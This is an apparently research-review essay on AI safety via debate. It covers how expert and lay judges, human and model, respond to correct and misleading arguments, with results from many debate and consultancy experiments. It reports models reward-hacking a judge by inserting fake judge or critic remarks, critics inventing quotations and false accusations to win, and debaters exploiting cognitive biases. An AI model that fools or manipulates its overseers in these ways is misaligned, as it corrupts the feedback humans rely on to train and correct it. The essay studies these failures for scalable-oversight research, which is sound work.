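Sceptics have a partial defence. Suppose a sceptic is sure that telepathy doesn't exist and thinks that half of all telepathy experiments have a hidden flaw. She expects a flawed experiment to give a positive result half the time, and a sound one to give a positive result by accident 5% of the time. In 200 experiments, she therefore expects 50 positive results from flawed experiments and 5 from sound ones. She should put the chance of a hidden flaw at 91% (50 in 55) after a positive result and 34% after a negative one. A parapsychologist who agrees with her about flawed experiments, but expects a sound one to succeed 80% of the time, should put it at 38% after a positive result and 71% after a negative one. The two can read the same report, reason correctly, and disagree about how likely the experiment is to be flawed.

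This defence applies only to flaws that the report doesn't reveal, so it doesn't justify marking down a randomisation method that the report describes in full.

MacCoun describes another acceptable reason to treat two conclusions differently, which is that one mistake may be worse than the other. A judge who wants to limit the harm should accept a claim only when its probability exceeds

cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

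If accepting a false claim would be nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, a judge should accept only claims she thinks are more than 90% likely to be true. MacCoun points out that this justifies a stricter standard for the verdict, but not reading the same evidence as weaker. If she reports only a verdict, nobody can tell whether she applied a stricter standard or read the evidence as weaker.

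Reviewers can also be biased without belonging to a camp. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals read one of two versions of a paper, reporting either that a treatment made a difference or that it didn't. Those who read the no-difference version found more errors and gave the same methods lower scores. Such effects may be smaller than the early experiments suggested. Discover notes that earlier studies had generally found larger effects than a later preregistered experiment of similar design, which Elson and colleagues ran with 127 reviewers.

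### New ideas and familiar ones

Reviewers in these experiments disliked a result, but an expert may also reject a proposal just because it is unlike anything she knows. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this during a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from a pool of 150, for 2,130 scores in all, without seeing the applicants' names. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower.

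The evaluators read a case for each proposal, which is a kind of argument. However, nobody knew which proposals deserved funding. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel research is less likely to succeed, in which case the low scores would be correct.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that researchers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The closest evaluators scored proposals about 1.1 points lower on a 10-point scale than the most distant ones did. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists see more of a proposal's faults. They also found signs that specialists ranked proposals, particularly the best ones, better than larger groups of less expert evaluators did. A harsh judge may therefore still be good at telling strong proposals from weak ones. In a debate, harshness need not favour either side if the judge applies it equally to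 both, but it will hurt the honest side if she applies it only to conclusions she finds strange.

Experts can miss a better answer even when they have nothing against it. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes experiments with strong chess players. (*Einstellung* is German for a mental set, the habit of reaching for a familiar method.) The players had to find the shortest win from a given position. The position allowed a famous five-move win called a smothered mate, in which a knight attacks a king hemmed in by its own pieces, and a less familiar win in three moves. All the players soon saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. The researchers later moved one piece so that only the three-move win remained.

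| Skill level | Found the three-move win with the familiar win available | Found it with the familiar win removed |
|---|---|---|
| International master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 0% | 100% |

Every player could find the shorter win, but the familiar one, a smothered mate, made it harder to see. To measure how much harder, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players the position without the smothered mate. The experts whose position included it did about as well as players three standard deviations below them, to whom they would almost never lose a game.

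A further experiment recorded where candidate masters looked. While they said they were searching for alternatives, they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. A judge who promises to consider the other side with an open mind may likewise believe she is doing so while still thinking about her own answer.

These results are more favourable to debate than they first appear. Greater skill helped, since half of the international masters found the shorter win and none of the candidate masters did. More importantly, the players had to find the three-move win themselves, whereas a debater would have told them the moves. A strong player can check a three-move win quickly and has no reason to deny it once she sees that it works. The experiment thus shows experts failing to search, which an honest debater can remedy. It does not show whether experts reject good arguments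 that are presented to them.

Ottati and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had been made to feel knowledgeable became less willing to consider other views. They called this the *earned dogmatism effect* and suggested that it occurs because society gives experts permission to be dogmatic. Robert Calin-Jageman repeated the experiments in 2018 and found that people became more closed-minded when they imagined a situation in which they were the expert, but not when they felt knowledgeable from doing well on an easy quiz. Both sets of experiments are poor evidence about how real experts judge correct arguments, because the participants were ordinary people and were not given a correct argument to judge.

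### Experts who receive good advice

Researchers have also tested how experts respond to correct answers. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, compared ordinary Americans with national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work. Everyone made a forecast, saw advice, and could then revise their forecast. The professionals moved less towards the advice than the ordinary people did, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The advice was a number with no reasons attached, so the professionals had no reasoning to check and could only decide how far to trust the source.

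Radiologists behaved similarly in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023). They examined chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimate of how likely each abnormality was. The system alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses improved when the estimates were confident and got worse when they were uncertain. The radiologists made two mistakes that partly offset each other. They gave the system's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent, though both came largely from the same image. Again they saw only a probability and could not ask what in the image it was based on.

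American judges often receive a score, with no argument to support it, for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on such scores and found that judges frequently override them, and that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Some of this resistance may be sensible. If one defendant goes on to offend or miss court and another does not, the first has the higher pretrial risk score only about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges can also take account of facts that the score leaves out, such as signs of remorse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when overriding a score makes a decision better or worse.

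A language model can explain its answers, so trials with doctors and chatbots are closer to debate. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Doctors were scored on their reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. The typical doctor with GPT-4 scored 76% and the typical doctor without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

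The trial's headline result does not separate doctors who rejected a good argument from doctors who never saw one. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told the *New York Times* that doctors had not listened when the model disagreed with them. But his colleague Jonathan Chen said that many had used it like a search engine, asking narrow questions, and that few had pasted in the whole case and asked for a diagnosis. Doctors who never asked for the model's diagnosis did not see the argument for it.

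Later trials found larger benefits. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors made treatment decisions rather than diagnoses. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2025) designed a system that made sure doctors saw the model's reasoning. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on the differences. Doctors who used it scored 82% when they gave their own opinion first and 85% when they saw the model's first, compared with 75% for doctors with ordinary reference sources.

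Of all these experiments, Everett and colleagues' trial gives the best reason to think that experts will accept a correct argument against their own view. In one version, the doctors committed to a diagnosis before the system told them where it disagreed and why. But they had less to give up than Sachs did, because a doctor who reads a new case has held her opinion for only a few minutes and expects to revise a first diagnosis when new information arrives. An average score also doesn't measure how often doctors who were sure of a wrong diagnosis gave it up.

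### Experts who follow wrong advice

Higher scores in these trials could mean that doctors had learned to recognise good arguments, or only that they had become more willing to agree with a model that was usually right. Researchers have to give doctors some wrong advice to tell the difference.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Their training did not fully protect them from the errors, and neither did having written recommendations to check instead of a bare label.

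Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%, so even the most experienced radiologists got most of those mammograms wrong. The suggestion was only a category, with no argument for it, so the radiologists couldn't have caught the error by finding a bad step in the reasoning.

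These radiologists trusted a wrong answer too much, while those in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave a good system too little weight. The difference may come from how the advice was presented, since the first group saw a definite rating and the second saw a probability. Encouraging experts to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. A second system arguing against the first might reduce both, but the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had no second system to point out the planted errors.

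## Debate experiments in which the judge lacks the facts

Debate adds the second system that those doctors lacked. Most experiments on it use judges who don't know the answer and have no firm opinion about it. Researchers want a gap between debaters and judge like the one that may develop between AI systems and their supervisors, and the easiest way to create one is to withhold information from the judge. Debate often helps such judges, and the mistakes they still make show what can go wrong even when a judge has no strong belief about the answer.

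### Hiding the story

Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts, including science fiction stories. The debaters have read the text, but the judge hasn't. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two early versions in 2022. Judges could skim the text for 90 seconds and then read one or two rounds of argument. The arguments didn't significantly change the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that these judges may have relied on what they had skimmed. It adds that the debaters had less reason to avoid lying because they faced at most one rebuttal.

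The same paper reports a longer form of debate at New York University, with many participants from the university's debate team. Judges saw only short passages of the story that the debaters chose to reveal, highlighted to show that the quotations were genuine. They could question the debaters and ask for more rounds, though each extra round slightly lowered their own score. They chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and was poor at defending wrong answers.

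Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. (LLMs are large language models.) They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Judges again couldn't read the story, and this is how often they chose the right answer:

| | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
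|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This result is encouraging because debate training rewards whatever persuades the judge.

Khan and colleagues also tested model judges with only the verified quotations, only the arguments, or both. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. This suggests that much of the benefit came from showing the judge the right passages, and that the arguments around them gave the dishonest side room to mislead. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

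### Why judges chose the wrong side

The New York University researchers read every debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each, and labelled the causes. A single mistake could have several. These were among the most common:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side didn't use important evidence when it was needed | 46% | 20% |
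| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

False intuition therefore contributed to wrong verdicts in about seven debates (4.5% of all debates) and six consultancies (6.3% of all consultancies). Having an opponent did not eliminate these errors, and the numbers are too small to tell whether it made them less common.

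These judges rarely began with a strong view. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The intuitions that misled them must therefore have been weak or have formed during the debate, perhaps as a hunch about how a character would behave. If hunches like these contribute to more than a quarter of mistakes, firm beliefs could well contribute to more. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists strong prior views among the things it did not test.

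Khan and colleagues also read the debates their human judges got wrong. The most common cause was that the honest debater argued weakly, usually because it had quoted the wrong passages. More capable debaters should make this mistake less often, but their skill may help less when a judge misses a clear argument, which happened in more than a third of the wrong verdicts in New York.

### When the judge can see everything

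An expert who judges a question in her own field usually has most of the relevant facts already. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) came closer to this situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which tested debate on nine tasks. In most of them, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and either the same model or a weaker one judged.

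Debate generally led to better verdicts than consultancy. The researchers also used a harder test, comparing debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate clearly helped all but the weakest judge. Debate helped a little or not at all when the judge could see everything, and on the text-only tasks Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate between copies of itself than it did alone. Even on the tasks with a hidden article, judges did best when they received the article.

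Kenton and colleagues then read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong side. Half came from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems. Each problem gives facts (such as "Fae is a cat") and rules, and asks whether a conclusion follows. The debaters defended two chains of reasoning, one correct and the other made by swapping "is" and "is not". In 11 of these 12 debates, the judge chose wrongly because of its own logical errors, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

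These arguments were simple, and the judge could check them from beginning to end. The judge was the same model as the debaters and had no prior belief to defend about whether Fae eats plants. So a judge can reject a correct, checkable argument even without such a belief. Because the researchers looked only at failures, we can't tell from these 12 debates how often this happens.

The other 12 debates used TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt people and models to repeat common misconceptions. Only one of the wrong verdicts came from a logical error, even though these questions seem closer to the kind that would produce an expert's confident mistake. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest side chose a reading that suited its answer. Two came from poor arguments by the honest side, two from inattention, and one from a debate that could not be settled without outside information.

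Kenton and colleagues also found that asking the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict usually made no difference or lowered its accuracy. They suspect that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. An expert who has her own solution to a problem may do the same.

### False rejections and false acceptances

When a judge has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, every mistake is both a false rejection and a false acceptance. To find out which error is more common, researchers need to have the judge rule on a single answer.

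In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer, and the results in New York depended on who the consultant was. Judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers that human consultants defended. Overall accuracy was 74% and about half of the consultants were honest, so judges must have rejected only about 12% of the right answers. With GPT-4, by contrast, judges accepted 13% of the wrong answers and rejected 26% of the right ones. According to the researchers, judges could often settle the question by catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, but when it told the truth they never quite stopped doubting it.

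*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also measured false acceptances and false rejections in debates. A model proposed an answer to a coding problem or a grid puzzle, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then ruled on whether the answer was correct. Each cell of the table gives false acceptances and then false rejections, as shares of all verdicts.

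| Debating model / judge | Judge sees only the answer | Proposer defends it (consultancy) | Proposer and critic argue (debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% / 10.8% | 18.3% / 0.8% | 8.3% / 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 16.0% / 21.0% | 27.7% / 2.5% | 18.5% / 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0% / 4.7% | 16.0% / 3.5% | 8.7% / 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 13.0% / 3.7% | 13.5% / 4.6% | 13.5% / 3.4% |
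| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 11.3% / 13.8% | 13.3% / 10.3% | 14.9% / 7.5% |

In a fourth format, the judge saw the answer and only the critic's first message. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and format, including eight of the ten with a critic, at least 70% of errors were false acceptances. In the Gemini debates, for example, the judge accepted 22% of the wrong answers and rejected none of the right ones. False acceptances were more common even though most of the proposed answers were right, which gave judges more chances to wrongly reject an answer than to wrongly accept one.

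Judges usually rejected correct answers less often than they accepted wrong ones, which is evidence against the worry that judges mainly fail by refusing to believe the truth. They rejected correct answers most often when they had to rely on their own reasoning. Opus 4.5 rejected about a third of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, and almost none once it had also read the critic's first message.

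The critic's freedom to agree explains much of this. The critic usually endorsed correct answers, so the judge heard two stronger systems support them and none attack them. In a debate with assigned sides, an opponent always attacks the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues tested a setup closer to this, in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges were much better at spotting wrong choices with debate than with a lone consultant who also chose its own answer, but they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

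Claude Opus reviewed the judges' errors to find the reasoning behind them. Judges who accepted a wrong answer had usually checked too little, while those who rejected a right one had generally constructed an argument for doing so, such as one based on a slightly mistaken rule for the puzzle. In one coding problem, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that the program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a bug it had invented, which the preceding line of code made impossible. Its instructions were to verify the program independently and be suspicious of the proposer's defence, and Elasky and colleagues think these instructions encouraged it to invent the bug.

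Counting verdicts can also hide cases in which a judge rejects a correct argument, because the rejection may lead to a false acceptance. In another coding debate, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Elasky and colleagues count this as a false acceptance, but the judge had dismissed a correct objection that it could have checked in a few seconds.

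Debate improved the verdicts of the first three judges in the table and made no clear difference to the other two. The first three judges had critics that were better than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they checked what the critics said. The other two had critics no better than themselves, and they checked less when they had a critic. The judge based on gpt-oss showed its own checking in at least two thirds of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in less than a third with one.

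Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances the more serious error in training, because they reward bad reasoning, while false rejections only withhold a reward from a good answer. That is reasonable if false rejections are random. But if the judge mainly rejects correct answers that contradict her beliefs, training could teach a system to tell her what she already believes, even if false rejections are rare overall.

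### Winning through style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can gain an advantage just from how it argues. In the results from October 2026, each of 369 people judged one AI-written debate about a detective story they had not read. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent person, chosen because readers of the original story had suspected that person most.

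In most of the debates, one side, sometimes the honest one, used a style designed to exploit a bias in human judgement. It might keep returning to facts from early in the debate, use logical fallacies, add needless jargon or write at greater length. Verdicts moved an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the style, though the evidence is compatible with an average shift of 3 to 14 points. Switching the style from one side to the other therefore changed the outcome by about 17 points. No single style had a clear effect.

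This probably overstates the effect these styles would typically have. Liu and colleagues first tried each debate on six AI judges, and kept it only if the style won over at least one of them and drove none away. But they wrote the same debate for everyone, while a system that knew its judge could choose a style to suit her.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap. The experiment used only four stories, and the correct side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the second pair may just have been harder. The two figures average about 52%, hardly better than guessing. Hearing both sides evidently did not help these judges much, though nobody measured how they would have done without a debate.

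The 30% of judges who noticed which side was using the style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who explained their verdicts in terms of physical evidence, rather than motive or opportunity, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave an explanation. Paying attention to physical evidence may have helped, or more careful readers may have been more likely to mention it.

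Liu and colleagues considered testing confirmation bias, which includes biased assimilation, but left it out because they could not easily induce it through wording alone. Their judges had read nothing about the crime before the debate, so they did not already favour a suspect.

### Training a critic to win

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided how the debaters should argue. Training lets the debaters discover for themselves what wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a judge that never changed. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the rewards. Reward hacking means earning those rewards without doing the task well.)

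Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained fake remarks from the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones held roughly steady. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%. The stability gained from self-criticism matters more than the slightly higher peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

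These results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every time. The model was solving nearly two thirds of the problems when training began, so the judge must have rejected many correct solutions, a result of judge hacking by the critic. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters. They also describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

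The critic became less honest during training despite the word limit. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early on it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded because it earned rewards only when the judge ruled against the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and made bold false accusations, which the judge often believed. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness.

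In one of their smaller experiments, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Learning the right answer was evidently easier for the critic than convincing the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or that the judge was too stubborn, but they have not shown which.

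The judge in that experiment may have had something like a mistaken opinion of its own. It had to rule on the final answer, not on the quality of the reasoning, so if it noticed a flaw in a solution, it might have to solve the problem itself to check whether the answer was still right. If it got the wrong answer, it would have to abandon its own work to accept the correct one, unlike a judge who has never read the story.

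### Why these results may not carry over to a confident judge

Most of the clear gains from debate came from experiments in which the judge lacked facts that the debaters could supply. A judge like Sachs already has the facts, so a verified quotation would not help him. When Kenton and colleagues gave judges all the facts in 2024, debate's advantage over letting them answer alone mostly disappeared.

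A confident judge also needs much stronger evidence to change her mind. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right in 88% of debates, so they were about 7.3 times as likely to choose an answer if it was right as if it was wrong (0.88 / 0.12). Suppose an expert learns that such a judge has watched a debate and chosen the answer the expert rejects. If she had given that answer a 5% chance of being right, she should now give it about 28%, and if she had given it 1%, about 7%. In both cases she would rule against the honest side, and Bayes' rule would justify that. She might learn more by watching the debate herself, but only if it contained an argument that she could check and would check fairly.

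Both debaters have to build a case for an undecided judge, but when the judge already believes the wrong answer, the dishonest side only has to stop her from changing her mind. She can help by supplying objections of her own. Raising a plausible doubt about one step may be enough. An undecided judge would weigh that doubt against the rest of the honest side's argument, but an expert may take it as confirmation of her suspicion that the argument contains a mistake.

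None of this shows that debate fails with experts. Khan and colleagues found that more capable model judges were better at recognising correct arguments, and an expert can check steps that a layperson must take on trust. To find out whether this makes up for the expert's confidence, experiments would need to record what judges believe before the debate starts.

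## Debate experiments that measured what the judge already believed

Two research teams have compared what judges believed before and after a debate. A third did something similar with people who knew that the AI system advising them was usually right. These experiments come closer than any others to testing debate on a judge like Sachs. But all the human judges were laypeople, and most were much less sure of their answers than he was.

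### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

To test debate on judges with firm beliefs, researchers need questions that divide people but have known answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

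The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block airborne viruses less well than surgical masks. Each judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could comment or ask questions in each round. Both debaters could cite web pages, and the researchers had collected misleading pages as well as reliable ones so that the debater defending the wrong answer had something to quote. Afterwards the judge answered again. In consultancy, one copy of GPT-4o argued for an answer chosen at random. The study ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and the table shows how often judges were right before and after.

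| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate ended 15.2 percentage points ahead of consultancy among mainstream judges and 4.7 points ahead among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics could be due to chance. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate, so the smaller lead among sceptics doesn't necessarily mean that debate works less well on people with mistaken beliefs. The groups differed in how they responded to a lone consultant. When a consultant argued against a right answer, mainstream judges gave it up 60% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time. The contrast between the two groups could also be due to chance, according to a statistical model that allows for each person having judged several claims.

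The sceptics' first answers were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges'. Somebody can doubt that masks work and still know that a cloth mask filters less than a surgical one. To find judges who were wrong, we therefore have to look at their answers rather than at whether they were sceptics. Rahman and colleagues did this for three levels of confidence.

| Confidence in first answer | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy | Right answers abandoned: debate | Right answers abandoned: consultancy |
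|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Debate corrected most of the judges who were wrong but unsure, and only a third of those who were wrong and confident. Consultancy corrected slightly more of the confident ones, though that difference could be due to chance. Debate's clear advantage was that far fewer judges abandoned a right answer than in consultancy.

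When a lone consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong. Knowing only that the judge had switched would therefore give a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (75/51) in favour of the new answer. In debates, the ratio was about 5 for unsure judges (61.5/11.8) and 2.5 for confident ones (33.3/13.1).

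When a system can choose which answer to defend, honesty is the better strategy only if the honest side wins more than half of the debates in which the judge starts out wrong. In this experiment, the honest side won well over half of these debates when the judge was unsure, half when the judge was moderately confident, and a third when the judge was confident.

The confident judges should have been fairly easy to persuade. Their final accuracy implies that about 70% of their first answers were right, so an argument with a likelihood ratio above 2.3 would have been enough to change a well-calibrated judge's verdict. A professor of mathematics is presumably right about probability much more often than that, and so has better grounds for keeping a first answer.

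Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved judges' scores from slightly worse than that (0.272) to slightly better (0.231), while consultancy worsened them from 0.266 to 0.335. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became about 20 points more confident, twice the increase in debates.

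The comparison between consultancy and debate has a serious weakness, because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then kept 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges don't seem to have known more, since first answers were about equally accurate in both phases. But careful readers are less likely to fall for bad arguments, and debate had its best results when judges had to resist them. Judges' improvement within debates doesn't depend on this comparison, although nobody measured how much they would have improved just by answering twice.

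### Models that imitated the judges

Rahman and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the judge, giving it a persona based on one of the human judges, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These imitation judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges had been right after 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona after 69.8%.

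Rahman and colleagues see promise in this for supervising advanced AI. But the imitation judges don't seem to have shared many of the mistakes of the people they imitated. They agreed with those people's verdicts in 66% of debates, and two judges who were right 78% and 70% of the time would agree in about 61% even if their mistakes were unrelated (0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30). An imitation sceptic may therefore be a good judge even if its verdicts are weak evidence of how a real sceptic would respond.

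### A false belief about supersonic aircraft

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges' general outlook barely predicted their answers, and each judge saw several debates. Carro and colleagues showed each judge only one debate and wrote questions that a false general belief would lead judges to answer wrongly.

The experiment covered ten scientific and technological developments, with a true and a false general statement about each. For supersonic aircraft, the false statement was that nobody has managed to build one that flies reliably at or above the speed of sound. Each topic also had ten pairs of specific statements, and the false statement in each pair fit the false general one. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the United States paid for exploratory research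 and then gave up because such flights weren't viable.

Participants first chose the general statement they believed, and about half chose the false one. Next they chose a specific statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn, and chose again. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed. Each had to keep to its own general statement, so in the debate about the ban, the dishonest debater argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

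Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged a debate, an increase that chance would not easily explain (p = 0.028). It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a single consultant. The debate group started lower, so part of its rise may be a drift back towards 50%. Also, 92 people guessing at random would match or beat its final score about 9% of the time. The individual changes of answer are better evidence. After a debate, 19 people switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, compared with 16 and 18 after consultancy.

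An appendix gives the results separately for people who began with the true general belief and those who began with the false one. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the appendix's percentages.

| General belief and procedure | People | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, debate | 47 | 61.7% → 70.2% | 6 of 18 | 2 of 29 |
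| False, debate | 45 | 20.0% → 44.4% | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 |
| True, consultancy | 48 | 60.4% → 58.3% | 10 of 19 | 11 of 29 |
| False, consultancy | 32 | 37.5% → 34.4% | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 |

Debate raised accuracy by 24 points among people with the false belief and by 8.5 points among people with the true belief. But twice as many people in the first group started with a wrong answer. Debate corrected 36% of the wrong answers in that group and 33% in the other, so the false belief made no visible difference to how often the honest side changed a mistaken judge's mind. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. None of the accuracy changes within a single group was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

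Judges who began with the false belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate, and the same was true of every other procedure the team tried, including votes and group discussions. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 61 to 70. Accuracy rose about 4 points more among judges who began with low confidence than among those who began with high confidence. This fits the pattern in the COVID-19 debates, but it too could be due to chance.

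A judge can reach the right verdict on one question without giving up the belief that misled her. To test for this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People with the false general belief were right 31% of the time before the debate and 48% of the time on the new question. People with the true belief went from 73% to 71%. This is weak evidence that the debates changed some people's general beliefs as well as their answers to the questions debated.

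The beliefs in this experiment were weak by design. The researchers chose topics that few people know much about, and average confidence before the debates was only 58 out of 100. They also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject expert checked them. Some are debatable. For example, a participant who says that nobody has 3D-printed a human organ counts as mistaken, but an expert might reply that it depends on what counts as an organ.

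### Models told what to believe

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the researchers told some of them to hold either the true or the false general belief, respond from that perspective, and ignore their other knowledge. The instructions allowed these judges to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate.

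| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
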